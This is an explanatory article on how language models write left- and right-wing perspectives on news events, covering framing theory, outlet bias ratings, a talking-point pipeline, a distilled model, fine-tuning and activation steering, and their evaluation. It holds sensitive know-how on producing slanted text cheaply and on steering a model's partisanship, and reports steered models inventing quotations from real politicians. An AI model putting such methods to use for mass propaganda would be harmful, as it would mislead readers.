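# Partisan Perspectives on the News Written by Language Models, and Their Persuasion Risks

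## How the same event becomes two political stories

A partisan perspective is a text that gives one political camp's reading of a news event. Newspapers, columnists and party press offices have long written such texts, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write them too. Given a stack of articles about an event and an instruction to retell it as the American left or right would, a model produces a readable version in seconds. Researchers use this ability to study how the two camps disagree, while propagandists use it to produce slanted news in bulk. Both uses depend on the fact that two reports can agree on what happened and still leave their readers with very different ideas of what it meant.

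### One pledge, two reports

At an online summit of 40 world leaders on 22 April 2021, President Joe Biden pledged to cut US net greenhouse gas emissions to 50–52% below their 2005 level by 2030. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) presented the target largely as a way to create jobs for electricians, autoworkers and farmers.

The Washington Times (2021), a conservative daily, mentioned China in its first sentence. It reported that Biden had committed the United States to an "aggressive" target while China planned to keep increasing its emissions for another decade. Meeting the target, it said, would take "drastic, costly overhauls" of the American economy. Further down, it reported that China had commissioned 38.4 gigawatts of coal plants in 2020, more than three times the total for the rest of the world, and put the cost at roughly $1,200 a year per American household.

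The New York Times report *Biden, Calling for Action, Commits U.S. to Halving Its Climate Emissions* (2021) opened with Biden putting "four years of official climate denial" behind the country. Within a few lines, it reported that Japan, Canada, Britain and the European Union were committing to steeper emissions cuts. Its main figure was $23 trillion, the insurer Swiss Re's estimate of what the world economy would lose by mid-century if warming passed 1.5 degrees Celsius.

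The two newspapers had much the same material but presented it differently. Both quoted Biden's call for the largest economies to "step up" and the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell on China "shamelessly" emitting more. President Xi Jinping had repeated an existing promise that China's emissions would peak by 2030 and fall to net zero by 2060. The Washington Times led with the first half, describing it as an intention to increase emissions, while The New York Times reported the second half as a pledge to reduce them. Xi also promised to "strictly limit" the growth of coal use. The New York Times added that this could prove significant, while The Washington Times added that China remained a top emitter from coal despite such assurances.

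The two newspapers' coverage differed as much in what it left out as in how it was worded. The Washington Times did not mention the new Japanese and Canadian targets, or that the United States has emitted more than any other country in history. The New York Times gave no figure for what a household might pay.

The $1,200 in one headline comes from dividing the climate-related part of Biden's $2.3 trillion infrastructure plan among all households over eight years, though Biden proposed to fund that plan through corporate taxes. The $23 trillion in the other is a worldwide loss from global warming, and the United States accounts for about 15% of current emissions. Neither number measures the pledge, but both papers disclosed where their figures came from. A fact-checker would find little to correct in either report, apart from loaded phrases that the other side would dispute.

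The contrast is not clear-cut. *The New York Times* also told its readers that the target would be "extraordinarily difficult to meet", that no law backed it and that a later president could undo it. Opinion on the left was also divided. The Flip Side's *Climate Summit*, a digest that sets commentary from the two sides next to each other, includes in its left-hand column a *Vox* writer citing activists who thought a fair American cut would be closer to 70%. The digest also includes *The Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board, which pointed out that even the 2020 lockdowns had brought emissions only 21% below the 2005 level.

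### Framing and agenda-setting

Communication scholars call what the two papers did framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, supplied the definition that much later work cites. A writer who frames an event picks out certain aspects of it and makes them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or credit, and what to do about it. A frame need not do all four jobs. Applied to the pledge, the scheme gives roughly this:

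| Job of the frame | The Washington Times | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | An expensive commitment that rivals will not match | Dangerous warming, and lost American credibility |
| Name the cause | China and its coal plants | The previous administration's retreat from climate policy |
| Pass judgement | Americans pay while competitors do not | A country that walked away from a shared duty is returning to it |
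| Suggest a remedy | None stated; the drift is against paying first | Deeper cuts at home, and diplomacy to bring China along |

Entman also explained that journalists can quote the other side, follow every other rule of objective reporting, and still convey one dominant frame, because scattered opposing facts do not form a rival account. Two examples of such facts are McConnell's complaint in The New York Times and the prediction in The Washington Times by John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, that the country would beat its target.

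Computer scientists use "media frame" more narrowly, for the angle from which a text presents its subject. In *Talking Point based Ideological Discourse Analysis in News Events*, Nakshatri, Mehta and colleagues (2025) had a language model write left and right perspectives on this same pledge. They worked with a list of 15 frame labels that includes economics, morality, security, health and public opinion. Opposing camps can share a label, as with the White House's promise of union jobs and The Washington Times' warning about household costs, which are both economic frames.

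Framing concerns how a story treats its subject. Editors also decide whether to cover a subject at all, and how prominently. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw studied the influence of these decisions in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, and published the result in 1972. They found that uncommitted voters ranked as most important the issues that their news media covered most. Agenda-setting is this influence over which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues.

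Later studies mostly fit the pattern. According to McCombs, the great majority of comparisons between the media's ranking of issues and the public's yield correlations of 0.5 or better, where 1 would mean that the two move together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. A correlation cannot show whether the media influence the public, since editors may be following their readers. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) described a decade of dispute over this question.

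The two ideas have since come to overlap more. In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) described how researchers moved from studying the prominence of issues to studying the prominence of their attributes, such as the cost of a climate policy. Both mechanisms can work without false statements. In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) give the example of Hillary Clinton's private email server, a legitimate story that received ten front-page articles in The New York Times in the eight days before the 2016 election.

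### How outlets get their labels

To train a model on how the right covers an event, developers must first decide which articles count as right-wing. The usual shortcut is to give each article the label of its outlet. AllSides, an American company that sells such ratings, places outlets on a scale from about −6 (left) to +6 (right) and counts anything between −0.99 and +0.99 as centre. It combines reviews by politically mixed panels with surveys in which ordinary people rate articles without seeing the outlet's name. At its competitor Ad Fontes Media, three analysts, one each from the left, right and centre, score each article and then discuss their differences.

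The methods do not always agree. In a blind AllSides survey in December 2024, 761 people scored The Washington Times at 0.04, almost exactly at the centre. A review panel gave it 2.57, and the company kept the paper at 2.00, or "Lean Right". The panel may have caught omissions that casual readers missed, or the survey may have used unrepresentative articles, a risk AllSides acknowledges because respondents see only a small sample.

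Ratings also leave out accuracy by design, and AllSides states that an outlet can be accurate and still biased. They go out of date, as when AllSides moved *The Bulwark*, a site founded by conservatives opposed to Donald Trump, from "Lean Right" to "Left" after a review begun in December 2025. A single left-right scale also can't show other disagreements. AllSides' editor in chief told CJR's *Bias Busters* (2025) that the system felt "too confined to the left/right binary".

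For machine-written perspectives, the variation within an outlet matters most. Two of the right-wing commentaries that The Flip Side collected on the pledge had appeared in *The Washington Post*, which AllSides rates "Lean Left", and in *Politico*. Nakshatri and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets, including *The Washington Times*, reported that the mineworkers' union supported Biden's climate agenda. They still gave every article its outlet's label, which they concede is sometimes wrong. They argue that occasional mislabeled articles should have little effect because they keep only themes that recur across many articles.

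Rating each article separately would avoid the problem. The Media Bias Detector's *Methodology* does this with a language model that scores articles from −5 (strong support for Democrats) to +5 (strong support for Republicans). However, the model tends to mark stories about reproductive rights as Democratic because of their subject, even where the text favours neither side. AllSides and the Media Bias Detector can also rank outlets differently. AllSides rates the Associated Press well to the left of *The Washington Post*, while the Media Bias Detector's ranking, which subtracts strongly Republican articles from strongly Democratic ones, puts the agency to the *Post*'s right. "Left" and "right" are working labels in this field, and nobody has established their margin of error.

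### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. A prompt is the written instruction and material that a user supplies. The model computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to follow the prompt, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the model further so that the likely continuation of an instruction is text that carries it out.

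The text that language models learn from includes a vast amount of partisan journalism and commentary. In articles on climate policy, conservative writers often use the words "costly" and "China" near each other, while progressive writers often do the same with "justice" and "jobs". A prompt that asks for a conservative column, or that contains several conservative articles, makes a model more likely to produce the conservative wording. Asking for a progressive column makes the progressive wording more likely. The model doesn't need political convictions to do this.

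### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of polarisation

A text of this sort may change what readers think, either by persuasion or, more objectionably, by manipulation. Persuasion, in the sense used here, offers reasons or information that people can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for instance through invented facts, a concealed author or faked public support. A column arguing that Biden's plan costs too much is persuasion, but posting it under 500 invented names, each presented as a worried Ohio parent, is manipulation, even though the argument is the same. Framing falls between the two because readers cannot weigh a consideration that the writer left out, and philosophers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

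Partisan text may also increase two kinds of polarisation between the camps. Issue polarisation is a widening gap between their policy views. If Democrats' average support for the pledge rises from 80 to 85 on a 100-point scale while Republicans' falls from 30 to 25, the gap widens from 50 points to 60. Affective polarisation is growing dislike between the camps' members, which researchers often measure by asking people how warmly they feel towards the other party. Either can grow without the other. In The Washington Times article, the $1,200 figure concerns the policy, while a Republican official's attack on "the left's radical, self-defeating green agenda" also concerns the people behind it.

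### Measuring a persuasion effect

Researchers use experiments to test whether a text changes minds. Suppose that 2,000 adults are randomly assigned to two groups, which should therefore be alike except for what they read. One group reads an article against the pledge, the other reads an article about gardening, and everyone then rates their support for the pledge from 0 to 100. The gardening group averages 58 and the other group 54. The persuasion effect is the difference, 4 points in the article's direction.

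Chance also affects the result. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about 25 points, 1,000 people per group give a margin of error of about 2 points, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 6. With 100 people per group, the margin would be about 7, and the same 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. An average change of 4 points could mean that everyone moved 4 points or that one reader in ten moved 40. It also doesn't show whether the article persuaded or manipulated readers, since a lie and a sound argument can both produce a 4-point change.

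Wording alone can produce far larger effects under the right conditions. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but 22% did when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. But people who read about climate policy often bring party loyalty and years of argument to it, which nobody had for an imaginary disease.

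Some researchers think machine-written partisan perspectives help people understand disagreement by showing where partisan accounts of an event agree and differ. Others think these perspectives endanger democratic politics by making slanted text so cheap that it can be produced without limit. A third group agrees that the text is cheap but thinks the danger is overstated, because people's political views are hard to change and slanted text was never scarce.

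## How a pipeline writes left and right perspectives on one event

Nakshatri and colleagues built a pipeline to write left and right perspectives on a news event from what left-leaning and right-leaning outlets published about it. A pipeline is a fixed series of steps, some performed by a language model, that turns source articles into finished text. If someone instead pastes an article into a chatbot and asks for a conservative version, the answer will mix the article's content with what the model learned in training about how conservatives write, and a reader can't tell which is which. The researchers ran the pipeline on 6,141 articles from 126 outlets about 24 news events of 2021. They used a version of GPT-3.5, the family behind the original ChatGPT, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

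The pipeline has five steps:

1. Extract up to four talking points from each article.
2. Group the talking points into themes that recur across articles.
3. Label each talking point left or right, according to the outlet it came from.
4. For each theme, write up to three viewpoints for the left and up to three for the right.
5. Combine each camp's viewpoints into one perspective on the event.

### Sorting the news into events

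The pipeline starts from articles that Nakshatri, Liu and colleagues had grouped by event two years earlier in *Using LLM for Improving Key Event Discovery* (2023). They began with an archive of about 1.8 million articles that 367 outlets published in 2021. They focused on the 207 outlets based in the United States and retrieved about 335,000 articles on 11 contested issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control.

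To find events, the researchers counted the daily articles on each issue and looked for spikes, because a burst of coverage usually means that something has happened. Within each spike, they grouped articles with similar headlines and opening lines. GPT-3.5 wrote a title and a one-sentence description for each group, and the researchers matched articles from the surrounding days to those descriptions. This gave them 611 events and about 40,000 articles, for less than $5 in model fees.

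The pipeline started with some articles matched to the wrong event. When the researchers checked a sample of climate articles by hand, 352 of 424 (83%) fitted the event they were matched to.

For the 2025 study, the team chose heavily covered events on four issues: coronavirus (eight events), the attack on the US Capitol (four), immigration (four) and climate change (eight). The climate events, which include Biden's emissions pledge, average only about 72 articles each, against roughly 400 for each Capitol event. The difference matters because the method depends on repetition, and a story that few outlets covered would provide little of it.

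### Turning articles into talking points

In everyday politics, a talking point is a line that a party wants its people to repeat. In the pipeline, it is a structured record of one key point in an article. The design owes something to the linguist Teun van Dijk, who argued that ideology shows in how groups describe roles and actions, including their own. GPT-3.5 takes one article at a time and fills in up to four records, or none if the article has nothing useful in it. Each record contains:

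- a short summary of the point;
- up to three people or bodies involved, and whether the article's author favours them, opposes them or does neither;
- who did what to whom (an actor, an action and a target), and whether the effect on the target was good, bad or neutral;
- the media frame, from the fixed list of 15.

The researchers call everything except the summary "metadata." The table below shows what some records for the pledge might look like. Only the actor, target, effect and frame in the mineworkers' row come from the pipeline's real output, and the rest is illustrative.

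| Summary of the point | Outlet leans | Actor and target | Effect on target | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target will create union jobs laying power lines and capping old wells | Left | Biden; American workers | Positive | Economic |
| Meeting the target will cost each household about $1,200 a year | Right | Biden; American households | Negative | Economic |
| The pledge puts America back at the head of climate diplomacy | Left | Biden; America's standing abroad | Positive | Political |
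| China keeps building coal plants while America cuts back | Right | China; American industry | Negative | Fairness & Equality |
| The mineworkers' union supports the plan in return for jobs | Right | United Mine Workers; Biden's climate agenda | Positive | Economic |

In these records, a "negative effect" can be either a harmful policy or a hostile editorial. In the real output for the pledge, the editorial board of *The Wall Street Journal* appears as an actor with a negative effect on the Biden administration, and CNN as an actor with a positive one, although both only commented on the administration.

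The model also makes mistakes. To justify using it for this step, Nakshatri and colleagues cite earlier work in which its predecessor, GPT-3, was at least 63% accurate at identifying the characters in a story and their roles, so many entries could still be wrong. They accept that the model may miss an important point in one article, but argue that any prominent point will appear in many others. This argument works for omissions but is weaker for errors the model makes consistently, such as misreading sarcasm, because repetition would reinforce them.

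### Finding the themes that recur

A few dozen articles can produce more than 200 talking points, many of them near-duplicates. The pipeline next searches for recurring themes, which the researchers call prominent talking points.

A separate program, an embedding model, first converts each summary into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar vectors, even when they share few words. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

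cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors' matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. In practice, vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

An algorithm called HDBSCAN then finds clusters, which are regions where many vectors lie close together. It suits the task because nobody knows beforehand how many themes an event has, and HDBSCAN doesn't require that number. It also leaves stray vectors out of the clusters.

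GPT-3.5 then cleans up the clusters, as Nakshatri and colleagues describe in their appendix. It names each cluster from the five points nearest the centre, giving a broad aspect, such as "Economic effects of the emissions target", and a short description. It compares each name with the seven most similar names and merges any pair that mean the same thing. It then checks whether the three points closest to each name discuss it, and the pipeline drops the clusters that fail. Finally, the pipeline assigns each talking point to the theme whose name it most resembles, if the similarity is high enough, and returns the remaining points to the pool for another round of clustering. Climate events had ten themes on average and Capitol events had 24.

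The appendix gives two different thresholds for how similar a point must be to a theme to join it. The threshold is 0.85 in the explanation of how points join themes, but 0.76 in the list of settings, which says the researchers picked the number after inspecting three climate events. A point about petrol prices with a similarity of 0.80 to the economic theme would join it at 0.76 but go back to the pool at 0.85. The difference probably matters little for themes with many points, since the later steps use the points closest to the theme, but it could matter a good deal where one camp has only a handful. Anyone rebuilding the pipeline would have to find out which number the researchers used.

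The pipeline clusters only the summaries and ignores the metadata, which the researchers say adds noise and makes the themes less clear. Judging from the table, including the metadata would also tend to separate the left's points from the right's, leaving no shared theme on which to compare them. For example, the union jobs and the household bill belong under one theme because both concern what the target would do to the economy. But one record lists workers as the target and a positive effect, while the other lists households and a negative effect, so clustering on those details could split them up.

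### Giving each point a side

Each talking point gets its outlet's label. In the 2023 dataset, Nakshatri and colleagues based those labels on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. They reduced its ratings to left, right, centre and a category for conspiracy and pseudoscience. They assigned outlets rated "left-center" or "right-center" to left, right or centre depending on their scores. The pipeline labels talking points only as left or right, so it doesn't produce a centrist perspective.

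In the worked example, the $1,200 bill counts as a right-wing point and the power-line jobs count as a left-wing one, as readers would expect. The mineworkers' support for Biden also counts as right-wing, which is more surprising.

### Writing what sets each camp apart

For each theme, the pipeline now has one set of points from the left and another from the right. To write the left's viewpoints, it gives GPT-3.5 the five left-wing points closest to the theme, along with their metadata and summaries of their source articles. It also includes the three closest right-wing points. GPT-3.5 must condense the left's material into at most three points that capture the left's bias, leaving out duplicates and anything that fits poorly with left-wing ideology. The pipeline writes the right's viewpoints the same way, with the sides reversed.

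The prompt is contrastive, meaning that the model must describe what distinguishes one camp from the other. Much of a plain summary of either side's coverage would repeat facts that both sides reported. For instance, Axios' *Biden pledges to cut greenhouse gas emissions by up to 52%* (2021) reported that the target was non-binding and about twice as ambitious as the one set under Barack Obama. Left-leaning outlets could use that fact as a sign of ambition, and right-leaning outlets as a sign of overreach. Given the other camp's points, the model can skip the shared facts and write about how each side uses them.

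For the economic theme, the pipeline might write a left-leaning viewpoint headed "Clean energy will bring secure union jobs" and a right-leaning one headed "Families will pay for a pledge that China need not match". Both headings are invented examples. A right-leaning viewpoint that the pipeline actually wrote about the pledge is headed "Uncertainty in global cooperation and skepticism towards US leadership" and expresses doubt that China, India and Russia would support America's climate efforts.

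However, the request for contrast means readers see the two camps where they differ most, because the prompt discourages the model from including what they share. The instruction to leave out points that don't fit has a similar effect. It relies on the model's assumptions about what left-wing and right-wing people think, which the pipeline was supposed to replace with evidence. For example, the model could leave out the mineworkers' support because it doesn't sound right-wing.

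The article summaries carry the same risk. The researchers added them because five isolated points may not convey the slant of the articles as a whole. But GPT-3.5 has access to the outlet's political camp when it writes each summary, so it can add the slant expected of that camp. Faulty summaries of articles on Biden's vaccine mandate led the pipeline to write that the right wanted stricter rules.

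### Combining the viewpoints

In the last step, the pipeline combines the left's viewpoints on every theme into the left's perspective on the pledge, and does the same for the right. With ten themes and up to three viewpoints on each, a perspective can have up to 30 short paragraphs, each with its own title, so it is closer to a briefing document than to a newspaper column.

The pipeline also summarizes the metadata for each theme and camp. It takes the half of the talking points closest to the theme and finds the three targets most often portrayed favorably and the three most often portrayed unfavorably. It then adds the usual actor and media frame for each target. In the researchers' example theme, the actors include Biden, Republican leaders in West Virginia and the mineworkers' union.

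A current model could take all 70 or so articles on a typical climate event in a single prompt and write both perspectives at once. The intermediate steps still have a clear advantage, because anyone who doubts a viewpoint can look up the talking points behind it, then the articles behind those. Nakshatri and colleagues advise users to have an expert check the output before relying on it, and being able to trace the sources makes that practical.

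### Training a small model to skip the steps

The full pipeline needs dozens of articles about an event and a call to GPT-3.5 for each one, plus more calls for naming, merging and writing. Nakshatri and colleagues also tried to get similar viewpoints from a single article with a much smaller model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used distillation, which means they trained the small model on the output of a larger one, and called the result Narrative-LLAMA.

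They built 1,100 training examples from the pipeline's output, choosing articles whose talking points were closest to their camp's viewpoints. Each example contained an article, a viewpoint from the article's own camp and one from the opposing camp.

Training had two stages. In the supervised stage, the model received an article and learned to produce the viewpoint of the article's own political side. This taught it to move from the details of one article to a broader argument about the event. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

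The second stage was preference optimisation, which also used the opposing viewpoint. For an article *x*, call the matching viewpoint *m* and the opposing one *o*. Let *p* be the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, and *p*₀ the probability that it assigned before this stage. Training pushes up the quantity

log [*p*(*m* | *x*) / *p*₀(*m* | *x*)] − log [*p*(*o* | *x*) / *p*₀(*o* | *x*)]

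Training should make the matching viewpoint more likely, relative to the opposing one, than it was at the start. If the matching viewpoint was twice as likely as the opposing one before training and five times as likely afterward, the quantity would rise from 0 to log 2.5, or about 0.92. The comparison with *p*₀ keeps the model near its starting point, so that it doesn't lose its ability to write while learning which side to take.

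The whole process took about three hours on eight graphics processors of a type that was already several years old.

Given a right-leaning outlet's article about Biden's first executive orders, both ChatGPT and Llama without the additional training listed the orders and the four crises they addressed, presenting them as Biden's own staff might have. Narrative-LLAMA instead wrote that Biden was going around Congress to impose his agenda. It had learned to summarize the partisan argument rather than list the orders.

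Narrative-LLAMA can't fully replace the pipeline, though, because it learned to write only the viewpoint of the camp that an article came from. Given a conservative article, it writes a conservative viewpoint, but its training didn't teach it to write the liberal reply. It also learned from GPT-3.5's viewpoints, including any that were wrong. Still, it shows how little is needed to pass the skill on to another model. At two bytes per parameter, a model of this size takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card, where no company can monitor its use.

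### Other ways to get partisan text from a model

Researchers have used at least three other methods. They differ mainly in where the partisan content comes from.

| Method | Where the partisan content comes from | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Articles about the event from each camp's outlets | A set of articles with outlet labels for every event |
| Persona prompting | The model's original training | A prompt |
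| Fine-tuning on partisan text | Posts or articles by each camp | A large collection of labelled text, and computing time |
| Shifting internal activations | The model's original training | An open-weight model, and labelled text to find the partisan direction |

**Persona prompting** means telling a model to write as a certain kind of person, such as a retired conservative voter. *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2023) mentions two early examples. Lisa Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 answer national opinion surveys as people from many backgrounds would, and Petter Törnberg and colleagues used election data to create personas for a simulated social network.

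Prompting a model with a persona is by far the easiest of the four methods because it needs no training and no collection of articles. The instructions that investigators recovered from one propaganda network were also prompts. But a persona relies on the model's general impression of the people it imitates. Unless the user supplies recent articles or the model can search the web, it has to infer what conservatives think of this week's news from what they thought of earlier news. A persona also imitates a voter, while the pipeline reports what outlets published, and these can differ because many conservative voters don't share the views of *The Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board.

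**Fine-tuning** is further training of a model on chosen examples. In 2022, Hang Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-2, one on liberals' tweets and the other on conservatives', and compared the attitudes toward politicians and social groups in their output. Zihao He and colleagues used the same tweets, 4.7 million from each side, to train a single model that could take either side. The tweets came from about a million American users between January 2019 and April 2020, and Jiang's team inferred users' politics from the accounts they followed.

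Each training example paired a request for a liberal or conservative perspective with a real tweet. If the tweet mentioned a well-known name, such as Trump or China, the request did too. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, could write from either perspective on request after 90 hours of training on one high-end processor.

He and colleagues then had the fine-tuned model write 1,000 responses on each of 16 topics and compared them with real tweets on the same topics. To compare stance, they measured how far the mix of positive, neutral and negative responses differed from the mix in each camp's real tweets. Across 32 comparisons, the fine-tuned model was closer to the real tweets than the original Llama 2 in 15, further away in 16 and equally close in one. It was closer in nine of the ten comparisons on COVID-19, but in only six of the 22 on abortion and on topics that members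 of Congress had tweeted about.

The dates may explain part of this. The training tweets ended in the first weeks of the pandemic, while the abortion tweets came from 2022, the year the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, so the model had learned the arguments of an earlier period. The fine-tuned model picked up each side's emotional tone more readily than its positions, and its tone came closer to that of the real tweets in nearly every comparison.

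**Shifting a model's internal activations** works without a partisan instruction. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) looked for political information in the activations of Llama 3.1, using the version with 8 billion parameters, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer for each piece of text. Such experiments require an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, because companies that offer a model only through a website don't give users access to its activations.

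Tam ran 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress through the model, recorded the activations at every layer, and trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The classifier gives each of the layer's 4,096 activations a weight. Together the weights define a direction, with Republican tweets tending to lie towards one end and Democratic tweets towards the other.

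The standard score for such a classifier is the AUC, the probability that it places a randomly chosen Republican tweet further towards the Republican end than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The AUC was 0.53 in the earliest layer, had passed 0.92 by layer 14, and reached 0.945 at layer 18, or 0.935 on tweets that Tam had held back from training. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. The two scores measure different things, and many tweets, such as holiday greetings, have no political content. Still, the gap suggests that the activations hold more partisan information than the model's answers show.

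Tam chose layer 18 for the next experiment because the partisan direction was stable by then, and the remaining layers could still turn a change in the numbers into coherent text. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* the partisan direction, scaled to length 1, there are two basic operations:

- removing the partisan component: *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*
- pushing towards one party: *h* + *αw*, where a positive *α* points towards the Republicans and a negative one towards the Democrats

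The pushes were between 15% and 30% of the length of *h*. Tam tried them on 150 unfinished sentences about contested subjects. When asked to complete "Medicare for All would", the model wrote about fairer and more effective care after a push to the left, and about "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. The pushes also changed answers to some questions without an obvious party line. When Tam asked for the best places to move to, the left-pushed model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, while the right-pushed model suggested Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa. Advice on cars and home energy barely changed.

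The published examples are more mixed than Tam's description of the changes as systematic and predictable. When pushed to the right, the model still completed "Repealing Obamacare would" with arguments against repeal. The left-pushed model argued against adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea that mostly Democrats have supported, while the right-pushed model defended it as constitutional. Removing the partisan component didn't reliably produce neutral text, and the model still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that a single direction may not capture all of the model's partisanship, or that later layers restore some of what the operation removes.

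The pushes also made the model invent evidence. The "nightmare for taxpayers" line came with a quotation attributed to Mo Brooks, then a Republican congressman, forecasting a tax rise of 20–30%. Other completions attributed statements to Barack Obama and Anthony Fauci. Tam could not trace these statements to anything the people had said. The speakers usually fitted the side that the model was pushed towards, which makes the inventions easier to believe. Someone could check a false quotation in the pipeline's output against the five talking points and their articles, but the Brooks quotation was produced from the model's activations and has no source to look up.

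## What the perspectives say and how faithful they are to each camp

The fullest published sample of the pipeline's output covers Biden's $1.9 trillion COVID-19 relief bill of early 2021. Nakshatri and colleagues sorted the bill's themes into categories by how the two camps treated them. The table below paraphrases the headings of one pair of viewpoints from each category.

| Category | Left-leaning viewpoint | Right-leaning viewpoint |
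|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Refusing to split the bill into parts | Resisting separate bills |
| Disagreement | Openness about vaccines, and better distribution | Doubts about how open Biden has been |
| Partisan battle | Fair distribution of vaccines, and health-care reform | Biden's team has made bad decisions on distribution |
| Agenda-setting | Biden's travel bans protect public health | Biden's order against the term "China Virus" is wrong |
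| Right only | None | Economic effects of a $15 minimum wage |

Vaccine distribution, the "partisan battle", was the most common theme, and both camps were arguing about the same thing. In the agenda-setting row, the two camps hardly discussed the same news, and someone who read only one camp's coverage might not have known there was anything to disagree about.

The empty cell means only that the pipeline didn't produce a left-leaning viewpoint on the economic effects of the minimum-wage rise from the articles it had on this event. The left clearly had opinions about the rise, since Democrats had put it into the bill.

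The agreement row may also not reflect real agreement. The White House wanted a single bill, and right-leaning outlets may have reported its refusal to split the package without sharing that view. The researchers published only the headings for these themes, which don't show whose resistance the right-leaning viewpoint describes.

Sometimes the camps criticized the same target but had different complaints. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) relaxed its mask guidance for vaccinated people in May 2021, both camps called the new guidance ambiguous. Left-leaning outlets wrote that it clashed with state and local rules, which caused trouble for retailers. Right-leaning outlets complained that the CDC had acted too slowly and questioned its leadership. The two camps had the same most frequent theme for four of seven coronavirus events.

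### Scoring agreement

To measure how far the camps agreed, the researchers gave GPT-4o, a later and stronger OpenAI model, both viewpoints on each theme and asked five yes-or-no questions:

1. Do they share at least one aspect of the subject?
2. Do they discuss similar people or bodies?
3. Do they view those people or bodies in the same way?
4. Do they approach the event from the same perspective?
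5. If their angles differ, do they still agree on something?

A theme scores one point for each "yes", or −1 if only one camp raised it. Of 22 themes, seven scored 4 or 5, eight scored 3, and seven scored 1 or 2.

The result depends heavily on how one counts the eight themes with a middle score of 3. Nakshatri and colleagues read them and found that the camps discussed the same subject and similar people, and agreed on some points, but saw those people differently. They therefore counted these themes as disagreements, which gives 15 disagreements and seven agreements. Counting them as agreements would reverse the totals.

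The first two questions also measure whether the camps are discussing the same subject more than whether they agree. The pipeline had already grouped the talking points by subject, so most pairs should earn those points even if the camps disagree sharply. But the instruction to write contrasting viewpoints lowers the scores. The scores are more useful for ranking the themes of one event than for judging how divided the country was.

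### Matching viewpoints to articles

A viewpoint could be clear and plausible but still misrepresent its camp, so the researchers tested whether left- and right-leaning viewpoints resembled articles with the same leaning. They gave GPT-3.5 an article and both camps' viewpoints on a theme from that article, labeled neutrally as "summary1" and "summary2", and asked it to choose the viewpoint closer to the article.

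They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of the articles a model calls left-wing that really have that label, and recall is the share of all left-wing articles that it finds. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a precision of 80% and a recall of 90% give an F1 of about 84.7%. The researchers averaged the scores for the two camps.

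GPT-3.5 scored 84.8 with the pipeline's viewpoints. Its scores by issue ranged from 79.9 on the attack on the Capitol to 90.3 on climate change. As a baseline, the researchers replaced each camp's viewpoint with that camp's three talking points closest to the theme, and the score fell to 73.4.

This test used articles that the pipeline had already processed, including some that had supplied material for the viewpoints. A harder test used 481 other articles on the same events, 234 of them from right-leaning outlets. GPT-3.5 was given each article with the three most similar viewpoints from each camp and chose the set that fitted the article. For comparison, it also labelled the articles without being given any viewpoints.

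The gain was much smaller. The viewpoints raised GPT-3.5's score from 73.5 to 76.6 without worked examples and from 78.1 to 82.7 with two. They raised Llama 3's score from 79.8 to 80.8. With 481 articles, each score has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so some of these gains could be due to chance. Two worked examples alone also helped GPT-3.5 more than the viewpoints alone did.

### What human readers found

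Graduate students in science and engineering who were not among the study's authors checked viewpoints on 84 themes from three events. They first judged whether each camp's viewpoints followed from the talking points and article summaries they were based on. They then looked for the viewpoints in an excerpt from the most similar article.

| Event | Followed from the material: left | Followed from the material: right | Found in the article: left | Found in the article: right |
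|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions pledge | 86% | 100% | 75% | 77% |
| Vaccine mandate | 100% | 91% | 91% | 70% |
| Refugee cap | 93% | 100% | 85% | 94% |

Neither camp scores consistently worse. Each percentage is based on a few dozen judgements at most, so changing one or two of them would shift it by several points.

The standard for "found" was also generous, because a camp can have up to three viewpoints on a theme and the students counted the set as found if even one appeared in the article. But it was strict in that the students saw only seven sentences and could have missed a viewpoint elsewhere in the text.

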